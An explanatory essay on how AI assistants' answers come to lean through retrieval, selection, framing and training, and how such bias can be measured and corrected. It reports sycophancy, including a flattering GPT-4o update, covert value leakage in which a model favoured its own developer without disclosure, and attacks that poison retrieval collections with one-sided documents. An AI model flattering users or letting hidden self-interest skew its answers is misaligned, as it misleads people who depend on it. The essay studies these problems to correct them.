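# Correcting for Bias in What an AI Tells People, and Whether They Can Tell That It Shaped Their Views

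## What does it mean for an AI's account to be biased, and to shape someone's view?

People now ask AI assistants factual questions that they once asked search engines, librarians or better-informed friends. The assistant finds sources, gives some more weight than others and words a summary, and each of those steps can favour one side of a disputed question. This raises two problems. The first is technical, and concerns how far a designer, or the system itself, can cancel a known bias. The second is whether a reader can find out that the system changed her views when she has to use those same views to judge.

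*Bias* (Kelly, 2022), a philosophical study, treats objectionable bias as a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. For a source of information, that standard is the evidence, so a *lean* is a systematic tendency to favour one side more than the evidence warrants. A single careless answer is only an error, and an answer can favour one side without leaning if the evidence favours that side too.

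### A parent's question

In an invented case, a school district proposes a four-day week, and a parent asks an AI assistant whether the change would harm her son's learning. There are ten studies, all equally large and careful. Six found harm and four found none, so a fair summary would be that the evidence leans towards harm but doesn't settle the matter.

Bias can enter an answer through the sources available to the assistant. If three of the four studies that found no harm are behind a paywall, the assistant can reach only seven studies, six of which found harm. The share finding harm rises from 60 to 86 per cent before the assistant has chosen anything. Bias can also enter through *selection*, meaning which evidence the answer includes and leaves out. An assistant that can reach all ten studies may still use only four. Bias can also enter through *framing*, the wording, order and emphasis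 given to the selected evidence. "Most studies find that a four-day week harms learning" and "Researchers are divided, and four in ten studies found no harm" describe the same ten studies, but they would leave the parent with different impressions before the school board meeting.

Selection deserves the closest look because it can mislead without a single false statement. For example, an answer could accurately describe the four studies that found no harm, with working links, and mention no others. A fact-checker going line by line would pass it, but the parent would mistake the minority finding for the finding of the whole literature.

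Something close to this happens in real systems. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added factually sound but one-sided documents to the collections from which four language models answered 210 controversial questions. When the added documents made up on average 18.9 per cent of the pro-and-con material on a topic, all four models' answers shifted towards the favoured side, and the shift grew with the share. This was a deliberate attack, but the parent's assistant could have the same problem without an attacker. Common quality checks would miss it in both cases, because they compare the answer with the documents the system fetched, and an answer that faithfully restates one-sided documents scores well.

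Omissions are also hard for an outsider to detect. *MABPD* (2026), which describes an automated detector of bias in news articles, examined 100 biased articles that the detector had missed. The bias lay in what the article left out in 46 of them, in the choice of sources in 32, and in subtle framing in 22. To spot an omission, both the detector and the parent need to know what is missing.

### How the answer gets written

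A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. It can answer from that training alone, but many assistants add a search step, in a set-up called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A component called the retriever searches the web or a stored collection for documents and ranks them by relevance to the question. The model then receives the question with the top few documents and writes its answer from them. The parent sees the finished text and perhaps a row of links.

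Relevance is the wrong measure for her purposes, or at least an incomplete one. All ten studies are highly relevant to her question, and a relevance ranking doesn't control how many of the top five found harm. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), rankings favour material that is well documented, recent and in a widely used language, so a question in Santali about a benefit scheme is answered from an English circular or not at all. It also cites a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that models make good use of the beginning and end of the fetched text but lose what is in the middle. Newer models may well do better. If the no-harm studies happen to be the older ones, the ranking will favour the studies that found harm, even though nobody designed it to take a side on school calendars.

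In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries through several systems to measure how much these steps matter. The hundred websites cited most by GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped by only about a quarter with the hundred listed most in ordinary Google results. The summaries also drew unevenly on the sources they cited. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, covered the forums and social media they cited about 22 percentage points less than other sources. Wikipedia, already the most cited site, got more than its share. A reader who only glanced at the links would have overestimated how varied the material in the summary was.

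The wording also became less tentative. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell by 40 per cent when GPT-4o-mini answered with search instead of from training alone, and they were 60 per cent rarer in Google's summaries. The 40 per cent figure is the better guide to the effect of search, because the other compares models from two different companies. Words of certainty also became rarer, but by less, so the wording was more confident on balance, as when the parent reads "the studies show" instead of "the studies suggest".

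Huang and colleagues established that the systems select and reword heavily. They did not judge whether a neglected forum post deserved more space, and often it would not have. Whether the result is biased depends on what the evidence warrants for each question. They also tested an older, small model and did not include human readers. Their measurements suggest only that there is plenty of room for bias at every stage.

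### What training adds

The model has tendencies of its own, even when it is given a perfect set of documents. Developers train it in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example questions paired with good answers. In preference training, the developer adjusts it towards responses that people, or other models standing in for people, rate more highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its version of this last stage. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

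The best-known tendency to come out of this process is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the parent writes that she dreads the four-day week, and her neighbour writes that he would love the extra day with his children, a sycophantic assistant gives them different readings of the same ten studies. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger so noticeably that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Its changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

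That episode fits a common explanation, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops: people prefer responses that agree with them, and training on their preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the model more likely to agree. Two other teams have reported results that cast some doubt on this explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. However, the models were small, and much of their fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so people's preference for agreement may have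 influenced the models through that data.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters did prefer the more agreeable response, but by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user was right. Sycophancy is agreeing with a claim that should be corrected. If the parent says she suspects the short week harms learning and the assistant replies that the evidence tilts that way, its agreement is not sycophantic. In the paper's tests, personal information increased sycophancy the most. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points. An assistant that remembers the parent's earlier complaints about the school board is in roughly that position.

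A model can also bias an answer towards something other than the user's opinion. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) uses the term *covert value leakage* for cases where a model's own values alter its answer, against the user's wishes and without disclosure. ("Values" here means preferences that the researchers infer from what a model states and how it behaves.) In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. The researchers found this by comparing many answers to prompts that differed only in the company's name, because no single answer would have revealed it.

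### When has the system shaped her view?

We can use the same kind of comparison to define what it means for a system to have *shaped* a person's view. The system shaped the parent's view if she would have believed something different had the system leaned differently, with everything else about her and her situation the same. Let *b*(*L*) be the probability she gives to "a four-day week harms learning" after reading an account with lean *L*. The system's lean shaped her view if *b*(*L*) differs from *b*(*L′*) for some other lean *L′* the account might have had, and the size of the difference measures the influence.

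The effect of a lean can differ from the change in a person's view. Suppose the parent is 80 per cent sure that the short week does harm, reads an answer built from the six harm studies, and remains 80 per cent sure. Her *belief shift*, the difference between her stated view before and after, is zero. Yet a fair account of all ten studies might have brought her down to 65. In that case the lean kept her view fifteen points higher, but a before-and-after survey would show no change. Her view can also shift when the lean has no effect, if she changes her mind only because she finally sat down to think about the question and would have done so whichever way the assistant leaned.

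The definition shares a known weakness with counterfactual accounts of causation generally. If the local newspaper would have persuaded her of the same thing the next morning, her final view would have been the same without the assistant's answer. Under the definition, the assistant then did not shape her view, even though its answer is what convinced her. Applying the definition to her belief at a set time before the paper arrives resolves most such cases.

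A fair account shapes views too, so "shaped" is not an accusation. If nine of the ten studies had found no harm, and the assistant had reported that, the parent should have ended up with a different view. Someone whose opinion no account could shape would be badly informed, however independent she felt. An account *misleads* her when it moves her away from the view the evidence would have led her to, or keeps her from reaching it, as happened with the parent who stayed at 80. So learning that an AI influenced her is not by itself a reason to return to her old opinion. She needs to know whether the account was biased, and in which direction.

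### What she might fail to notice

Three separate things can escape her.

A reader may not notice the bias in an AI's answer if it reads well, its links work, and nothing on the page shows that studies were left out. The bias is even harder to notice when the AI agrees with the reader. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants often described models that merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair".

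She may not notice that her view has changed. If she never wrote down what she thought in March, she may sincerely say in May that she has always had doubts about the four-day week.

Or she may know that she changed her mind but be wrong about the cause. When asked why, she truthfully cites the studies but leaves out that the assistant picked them. A person can make this mistake even when she knows the system is biased, because she believes she allowed for it. Experiments are needed to measure how often people fail in each of these ways, and an experiment that tests for one does not settle the others.

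Kelly argues that our views about a topic influence and constrain, rationally as well as psychologically, which sources we judge to be biased about it. A parent who has come to believe that the short week is harmless will find an assistant that agrees with her sensible, and a report of the six harm studies slanted. If the assistant produced that belief, it also changed how she would judge whether the assistant is biased, and paying closer attention would not remove this difficulty.

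This connects the two problems. Most people cannot read ten education studies, let alone judge them, so they hold beliefs on the strength of someone else's knowledge without being able to check it, which philosophers call *epistemic dependence*. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from a 1985 paper by Hardwig and points out that people may come to depend on AI systems in this way, as they already do on scientists and journalists. If the parent can detect the assistant's influence, she can do some of the correcting herself, by asking for the missing studies or discounting what she read. If she cannot, the system and its designers must do more of it by applying an *offset*, a deliberate adjustment meant to cancel a known lean, before the answer reaches her. She then has to trust that they measured the lean properly and did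 not overshoot, because too large an offset creates a lean in the other direction, which she would be no better able to notice.

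## When can a known bias be corrected, and by how much?

An offset has to be the right size, but a biased answer doesn't contain enough information to work out that size. In the example of the ten studies on the four-day week, if the parent's source reports every study that found harm but only one in four of those that found none, she sees six studies that found harm and one that didn't, as she did with the paywall. The share finding harm is again 86 per cent instead of 60.

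### Counting for the missing studies

If she knows the one-in-four rate, she can undo the selection. The no-harm study she can see stands for itself and three she can't, so she counts it four times. Every harm study was shown, so she counts each of those once. That restores the original six harm studies and four no-harm studies. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Each item counts for one divided by its chance of being shown, which here is 1 ÷ ¼ = 4 for a no-harm study and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for a harm study.

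The correction is accurate only if she has the right rate. If she wrongly believes that the source passes on one in eight of the studies that found no harm, she counts the lone one she saw eight times. That gives six studies against eight, so the share finding harm drops to 43 per cent and she concludes that most studies found none. If she takes the rate to be one in two, she gets six against two, or 75 per cent, and has removed only part of the bias.

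She may not need an exact figure, though. The two sides are equal at a rate of one in six, so to conclude that most studies found harm, she only has to be confident that the source passes on more than that. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias on the summary receiver operating characteristic* (2024), which concerns studies of diagnostic tests, recommends this kind of check, testing whether the conclusion holds under several accounts of how the selection worked.

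Chance can also make a single corrected answer wrong. "One in four" may mean that each no-harm study has a 25 per cent chance of being shown. In that case the source shows none of the four about 32 per cent of the time, one 42 per cent of the time, and two or more 26 per cent of the time. The parent's corrected count is then zero, four, or at least eight. The average is four, which is right, but she has only one answer, and its corrected count may be far from four. A developer who applies the same weights across thousands of questions can rely on the average much more safely.

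The weighting also assumes that the study she sees resembles the ones she doesn't. An advocate who wanted to look balanced could pass on only the weakest of the four no-harm studies, and counting it four times wouldn't give her the evidence from the three better ones.

When the pass rate is zero, weighting can't correct the bias, because she has no studies from the missing side to weight. She has to search for them somewhere else. Just knowing how many studies exist helps somewhat. If a register lists ten and she has seen six, all finding harm, then between 60 and 100 per cent of the ten found harm. Medicine has registers that record trials whether or not anyone publishes the results, and *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) combines them with the weighting method.

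### Where the rate comes from

Scientists have the parent's problem whenever they read a research literature. Journals tend to publish striking results more readily than dull ones (*publication bias*), so a *meta-analysis*, which pools the studies on a question, will usually overstate the effect. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to correct for this once we know how a study's result affects its chance of publication. The correction requires only the ratio between the chances for different results. For example, a source that reported half the harm studies and one in eight of the others would show fewer studies, but the mix would still be six to one on average.

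One way Andrews and Kasy estimate the ratio is with replications, in which a second team repeats a published experiment on new participants. If journals published everything, significant results that lost significance when repeated would be as common as insignificant results that gained it, because both come from the same process. If thirty results lose significance for every one that gains it, journals must have been thirty times as likely to publish the significant ones. Andrews and Kasy estimated a ratio of more than thirty for replication projects in experimental economics and psychology. The method can fail if teams publish replications only when they debunk the original.

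The ratio varies widely between fields, and its direction may vary too. In research on the minimum wage, Andrews and Kasy found that studies reporting a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those reporting no significant effect. For studies of mass deworming and children's weight, they estimated that non-significant results were more likely to be published, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection. If non-significant results were in fact favoured, correcting for bias with the thirty-to-one ratio from psychology would have increased it.

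In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the weighting on a question for which later replications gave something close to the right answer. Dozens of laboratories in the ManyBabies 1 project measured how much infants prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with babies, and reported their results whatever they were. The estimate from the earlier literature was 0.69 standard deviations. As a forecast, it was too high for 89.4 per cent of the replication results, whereas an unbiased forecast would be too high about half the time.

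Li and colleagues then used an outside estimate of publication bias. In a database of meta-analyses in developmental psychology, significant results in the expected direction were an estimated 4.70 times as likely to be published as other results. When they gave studies without such results 4.70 times the weight, the forecast was too high for 52.9 per cent of the replications. They had also fitted a standard correction to the original studies alone, which raised the estimate from 0.69 to 0.92, further from what the replications found.

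That failure was not unusual. Li and colleagues cite a comparison by Kvarven and colleagues of 15 psychology topics, in which meta-analyses overstated effects nearly threefold on average and three established corrections barely helped. They suggest this may be because each method has to estimate how severe the selection was from the same studies it is correcting, and there are often few of them. The parent has the same problem if she has only the assistant's answer, because she would have to estimate the bias from the answer itself.

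Correcting with an outside ratio can also leave much of the error in place. In a second project, on whether infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones, the same ratio of 4.70 closed only about a fifth of the gap between the literature and the replications. That literature showed less sign of selection, and reweighting can't remove error that selection didn't cause.

### How far one finding should move her

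From a fair count, the parent learns what the literature found, but she wants to know whether the short week would do harm. For that she needs the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another. Here it is the probability of the evidence if the harm is real, divided by its probability if the harm isn't.

Studies make mistakes, so suppose each one finds harm with probability 0.6 if the harm is real and 0.4 if it isn't. If the parent picks a study at random and it found harm, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If it found no harm, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. A ratio of 1 would mean the evidence was equally likely whether or not the harm is real, so it should not change her belief.

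She multiplies this ratio by her odds, which are the probability that the harm is real divided by the probability that it isn't. If she starts undecided, her odds are 1. One finding of harm raises them to 1.5, a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 per cent. As long as the studies' errors are independent, she can multiply again for each further finding of harm, and each finding of no harm cancels one finding of harm. All ten studies together leave two findings of harm uncancelled, so her odds should be 1.5² = 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. The seven that her source showed her leave five uncancelled, so if she takes them at face value, her odds reach 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, a probability of 88 per cent. In this example, the selection has added 19 percentage points to her confidence.

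Now suppose she hears from an advocate for the five-day week, who has read all ten studies and will mention one that found harm if there is one. He truthfully tells her that at least one found harm. If the harm is real, the chance that he can say this is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.9999. If it isn't, the chance is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.9940. The likelihood ratio is about 1.006, which raises her probability of harm from 50 per cent to 50.1. This barely changes her view because he was almost certain to have such a study to mention whether or not the harm is real, whereas a study she picked at random could easily have found no harm.

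The advocate's report is stronger evidence when he shows more studies. The table gives the likelihood ratio for different numbers of findings of harm, first when the parent picked the studies at random, and then when the advocate had room for exactly that many, chose from ten studies, and showed only findings of harm.

| Findings of harm shown | Ratio if picked at random | Ratio if an advocate chose from ten |
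|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.006 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 57.7 |

A finding loses almost all its value when the person reporting it has chosen one study from ten. When he shows all ten, the two columns agree because he has left nothing out.

### The speaker's rule

To compute the second column, we had to know how the advocate chooses. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses this dependence for filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone selected because it supports a conclusion. In its example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

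Yudkowsky answers that the probability could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to report. If he settled on those three before seeing any results, it is 89 per cent. If he names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is 59 per cent. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6 per cent. The listener needs to know the speaker's rule, which the statement doesn't reveal, to work out how likely he would be to make that statement under each possibility.

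When a speaker stops can also matter. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a listener's confidence should rise with each point an advocate makes and then drop when he finishes, because until then he might have had more. This applies to the parent's advocate if he has time for all ten studies and reads out only those that found harm. After the sixth, the parent knows that at least six found harm, so the ratio is 3.8 and her confidence is 79 per cent. When he stops, she learns that exactly six did. The ratio falls to 2.25 and her confidence to 69 per cent, the same as if she had seen all ten studies.

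So she can recover the whole picture from a source with a pass rate of zero, which reweighting could not do. She can do this because she knows that there are ten studies and that the advocate will mention every one that helps him. She can rarely draw the same inference from where an AI's answer stops, since it may stop after six studies simply because it is long enough.

### When silence is informative

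Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out how much a listener can learn from silence. In his *persuasion game*, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality. He may report or conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. His commission grows with how much the buyer purchases. Milgrom proved that when both sides reason well, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

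If the advocate could prove that all ten studies found harm, he would, so a parent who hears no number concludes that he has nine at most. An advocate with nine then does better to say so than to let her assume a lower number, and once he would disclose nine, she takes silence to mean eight at most. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only an advocate with no findings of harm has nothing to gain by speaking. Withholding is therefore pointless, because the parent assumes the worst about whatever he withholds.

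The result needs the strong assumptions that the salesman cannot lie, that the buyer knows which way he wants to push her, and that he can report without expense or effort. Milgrom points out that his model also lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", so she can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He also studied a version in which the buyer can take in only a few items of information. It has an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he reported.

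This reasoning fails if the listener doesn't know what information the speaker has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product test sometimes gives no clear result. A seller with a bad result can then keep quiet and pass for one with an unclear result. The parent might face the same problem with the district's own evaluation of a trial year. Suppose there is an even chance that the district never carried one out, and that any evaluation was equally likely to find harm or no harm. If she knew that an evaluation existed, she could infer from the advocate's silence that it found no harm. Since she doesn't know, there is only a one in three chance that he is hiding an evaluation that found no harm.

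Many listeners are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't heard unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. Someone who asks an assistant about school calendars once will probably never get such feedback.

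An AI assistant resembles Milgrom's salesman even less than the advocate does. A study may be missing from its answer because the model passed over it, the retriever never found it, or a paywall blocked it, and the parent can't tell which. She also doesn't know the assistant's goal, if it makes sense to say it has one. If she assumes that every missing study was concealed, she will infer a bias that isn't there.

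Yudkowsky discusses the remedy used in court, where two opposed advocates each have a reason to bring up what the other leaves out. He thinks this is almost as good as one honest inquirer when a question has just two sides, but many questions have more. He also warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore anything unwelcome. The six studies the advocate read out were genuine, so the parent should still end up at 69 per cent rather than return to 50.

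### Correcting twice

A parent who knows the exact size of an assistant's bias can still go wrong by correcting for it, if the developer has already done so. Suppose accounts are scored from 0 to 100 by how strongly they point to harm, and a fair account of the evidence scores 60. The assistant's raw answer scores 70, a bias of +10. Its developer has measured the bias and now removes it, so the answer the parent reads scores 60. But she has read a warning that this assistant exaggerates harm by ten points, so she takes off ten and ends up at 50.

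Her error is −10, as large as it would have been if nobody had corrected anything, and in the opposite direction. If *L* is the lean, *s* the system's offset and *r* the reader's discount, the error that remains is

*L* − *s* − *r*,

which is zero only when the two corrections add up to the lean. Here it is 10 − 10 − 10. This is *double correction*, and neither party has to make a mistake for it to happen. The warning may have been accurate when someone wrote it, before the developer fixed the problem.

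When weights are used, correcting twice can cause a larger error than the original bias. If the system has already counted the lone no-harm study four times, it reports six studies that found harm against four that did not. A parent who multiplies the no-harm side by four again gets six against sixteen, and believes that 27 per cent of the studies found harm. That is 33 points below the correct figure of 60 per cent, while the uncorrected 86 per cent was only 26 points above it.

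A parent who doesn't know whether the system has corrected its answer can hedge by taking off five points. She will be wrong by five either way, but she avoids the risk of being wrong by ten. Warned readers may take off some other amount, or nothing. It would be better if the developer told her, next to the answer, what the system had corrected for, in which direction and by how much. If she sees only a general notice that the assistant "may be biased", she may take something off without knowing whether any bias is left to remove.

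### What a corrector has to know

A rough correction can still reduce error. If the lean is +10, any offset between 0 and 20 leaves a smaller error than no offset at all. An offset above 20, or one of any size in the wrong direction, leaves a larger error. Whoever makes the correction must therefore be right about the direction, but can estimate the size roughly, as long as the estimate is less than twice the true lean. The tolerance can be narrower when a conclusion depends on which side has more studies. In the parent's case, the majority flipped once she took the rate to be below one in six.

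It also matters whether the source ever shows evidence for the missing side. If it sometimes does, the corrector can give that evidence more weight. If it never does, somebody has to search elsewhere, or at least find out how much evidence exists and how the source chooses what to show. Before changing anything, the corrector must also know whether someone else has already adjusted for the bias.

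A developer can find out most of this by testing the assistant on questions where researchers have already gathered the whole literature, and counting how often each side's studies appear in its answers. The parent has only one answer to one question, so even if she has read about the bias, she can't tell from that answer whether the developer has already removed it.

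## How can a system correct the sources it presents, and what mix is right?

A developer who has measured a system's bias can correct for it by changing which documents the model receives before it writes. The developer then has to decide what a fair set of documents is, and people who agree that a system is biased may still disagree about that.

Huang and colleagues measured a difference in sources between AI search and ordinary search, and other products show it too. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and to Google and Bing. AI answers had 4.3 links on average, compared with 10.3 for a page of ordinary results. Of all the websites that came up, 37 per cent appeared only in AI answers. Grok gave no links in 82 per cent of its answers,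 and Gemini gave none in 38 per cent, so their readers often had no linked source to check.

Different sources aren't necessarily more slanted. Zhang and colleagues compared the sources' politics using ratings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. All eight search engines cited outlets that were left of centre on average, and the AI engines were no more neutral than Google and Bing. These ratings describe whole outlets, so they can't show whether a particular answer was slanted or whether the evidence on that question favoured one side.

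### Two for, two against, one neutral

Yang and colleagues showed that adding accurate but one-sided documents to a collection shifts a model's answers. As a defence, they built a small program that runs between the retriever and the model.

The retriever returns fifty documents, ranked by relevance. A classifier labels each of the top twenty as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question. The program keeps the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If the top twenty don't contain enough of one kind, the program searches down to the fiftieth. If it still doesn't find enough, it fills the remaining places by rank, regardless of label. It then adds a warning to the prompt that the documents may be unbalanced, and an instruction not to let one long or forceful document decide the answer.

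The program doesn't need information about which documents somebody planted. It also adds little computing time, since on a graphics processor the labelling took about 1.5 per cent as long as writing the answer.

To test it, Yang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each answer supported the proposal in the question, opposed it or stayed neutral. They scored these as +1, −1 and 0 and called the average the stance score. If six answers in ten support the proposal, three are neutral and one opposes it, the stance score is +0.5. They left out refusals, because counting a refusal as 0 would make a system look balanced when it had declined to answer.

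The test used the same 210 questions as the attack, on 42 topics without a widely accepted answer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers in the main experiment. Its score was +0.373 with the largest share of added documents, 18.9 per cent, when they all favoured the supporting side. The full method reduced it to +0.024. When the added documents favoured the opposing side, the score went from −0.325 to +0.019. Across four shares of added documents and both directions, the method moved the score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero. The two smallest reductions, both at the lowest share of 6.4 per cent, were not statistically significant.

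Most of the correction came from changing the documents, which makes sense because an instruction to be fair can't give the model a study it never received. At the highest share, when the added documents were on the supporting side, the instruction alone lowered the score from +0.373 to +0.256 and the quota alone lowered it to +0.153. When they were on the opposing side, the instruction alone barely helped, moving the score from −0.325 to −0.291, while the quota alone moved it to +0.038.

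Nor does it help much to ask for variety. Yang and colleagues also tried a standard method of diversifying search results, which picks documents that differ from one another in content. With the added documents on the opposing side, it let in slightly fewer of them than the quota did, yet it left a score of −0.148. Five documents can make five different points and all be on the same side. (With the added documents on the supporting side, the two methods did about equally well.)

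Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the highest share with four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot. When the added documents favoured the supporting side, scores that had ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 fell to between +0.045 and +0.063. In three of the four models, the remaining lean was still distinguishable from zero. It could come from the models themselves, from the model that judged the answers, or from differences in style between the two sets of added documents, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

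A score near zero doesn't show that each answer is balanced, because the score is an average over many questions. A system that argued for the proposal on half the questions and against it on the other half would also score zero. Grades of individual answers are more reassuring. On the collection without added documents, another model graded how well each answer covered the relevant arguments, and the method raised the average grade from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two human graders who read a sample also preferred the coverage in the corrected answers, but by a smaller margin.

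### Where the quota fails

The program couldn't fill its quota in ten of 420 cases, each time because the classifier found no neutral document among the fifty. When the question was whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription, it used three supporting documents and two opposing ones, and the answer was in favour, as it was without the defence.

Every test case had documents on each side. Under the rule, if the fifty documents included no opposing one, the program would fill the two empty places by rank, and the model could receive four supporting documents and one neutral one. As with a pass rate of zero, somebody would have to search elsewhere for opposing documents.

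A wrong label can do the same damage without anyone noticing. For the question of whether electronic voting is the best method, two documents defended voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both as opposing because of their hostile tone. The quota looked full, but the model received four supporting documents and no opposing ones, even though the top twenty included seven genuine opposing documents. It also received more of the planted documents than it would have without the defence. The classifier labelled 90.5 per cent of the added documents correctly, but the selection depends on five labels all being correct. At least one of the five was wrong in 23 to 30 per cent of cases, depending on the direction of the added documents.

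Labelling errors that all go in the same direction are worse than scattered ones. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that language models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. If a program used such labels to balance its sources, neutral articles would take some of the places meant for left-leaning ones, while articles that really lean right would fill the places meant for the right. The selection would then lean right even though its labels were evenly split.

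### Balanced documents, unbalanced answers

Suppose the labels are all correct and the documents are evenly split. The answer can still lean, because the model doesn't give every document the same weight and may have a tendency of its own. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured both effects. They gave four small open models 200 political questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and told the models to choose on the basis of the documents supplied. By varying the leaning of the document in each position, they found that a simple sum predicted the choices well:

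*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *m*

*R* is the lean of the answers across all the questions, from −1 if the model always chose the left-leaning answer to +1 if it always chose the right-leaning one. *E*₁ is the average lean of the documents in first position on the same scale, and *w*₁ is how strongly those documents influence the model's answers. The last term, *m*, is the lean that remains when the documents in every position are balanced on average. Llama and Gemma mostly followed the documents at the top of the list, while Qwen's weights were more even across positions.

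In an invented example, a model's weights add up to 0.8 and its *m* is −0.2. Evenly split documents would leave its answers at −0.2. To bring the answers to zero, the documents would have to average +0.25, so 62.5 per cent of them would have to come from the right. If *m* were −0.9, even a set drawn entirely from the right would leave the answers at −0.1, so no choice of documents could bring them to zero.

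Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, estimates the weights for a given model and then chooses and orders the documents. It aims for a predicted lean within 0.1 of zero while keeping the documents as relevant as possible. With five documents per question, the measured leans on the political questions changed as follows.

| Model | Lean before | Lean after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.25 | +0.04 |
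| Gemma 2 9B | −0.135 | −0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.365 | +0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.42 | −0.04 |

Gemma hardly changed. It had refused a third of the questions before the correction, and the predictions for it were inaccurate. The method also overshot once, moving Qwen from −0.38 to +0.14 with two documents per question. Models that are harder to correct also need less relevant documents. On a scale from 0 (the five least relevant of twenty candidates) to 1 (the five most relevant), Llama's corrected documents scored 0.999 and Qwen's 0.877.

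The main difference is that Yang and colleagues' quota balances the documents given to the model, whereas FARO balances the model's output, and will feed a left-leaning model extra documents from the right to do so. FARO can therefore offset a lean that the quota leaves in place, but the developer has to measure each model first, and presumably again after every update. A reader who counted the links under a corrected answer might also find more from the right than the left and discount the answer for it, which would correct for the same lean twice.

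The models in this test were small and, by 2026, old. They chose between two prepared answers, which is much simpler than writing one. FARO looks like a sound idea, but it still needs to be tested on the assistants people use.

### Taking the slant out of an article

Some AI products only summarise an article the reader has already opened. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries that the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet made of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. About 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones received a summary less slanted than the original. Of the neutral articles, 95 per cent received a neutral summary.

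These summaries removed slant far more often than they added it, even though nobody had asked for balance. But the effect was uneven for articles about Republicans. The browsers toned down 41.2 per cent of the favourable ones and only 22.6 per cent of the hostile ones. For articles about Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9 per cent of the favourable ones and 33.3 per cent of the hostile ones.

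Correcting individual articles can therefore make the whole set lean to one side. If someone reads summaries of a hundred articles favourable to Republicans and a hundred hostile to them, about 59 of the first group will still be favourable and about 77 of the second will still be hostile. The original articles were evenly balanced, but the summaries lean against Republicans, even though hardly any of them is more slanted than its source.

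The asymmetry may have an innocent explanation. After reading a sample, Xia and colleagues suggest that it may reflect differences in how the articles express support and hostility. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain. A language model, GPT-5.2, rated the articles and summaries. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, its ratings matched those of human raters on 92 per cent of stances towards Democrats but only 82 per cent of stances towards Republicans.

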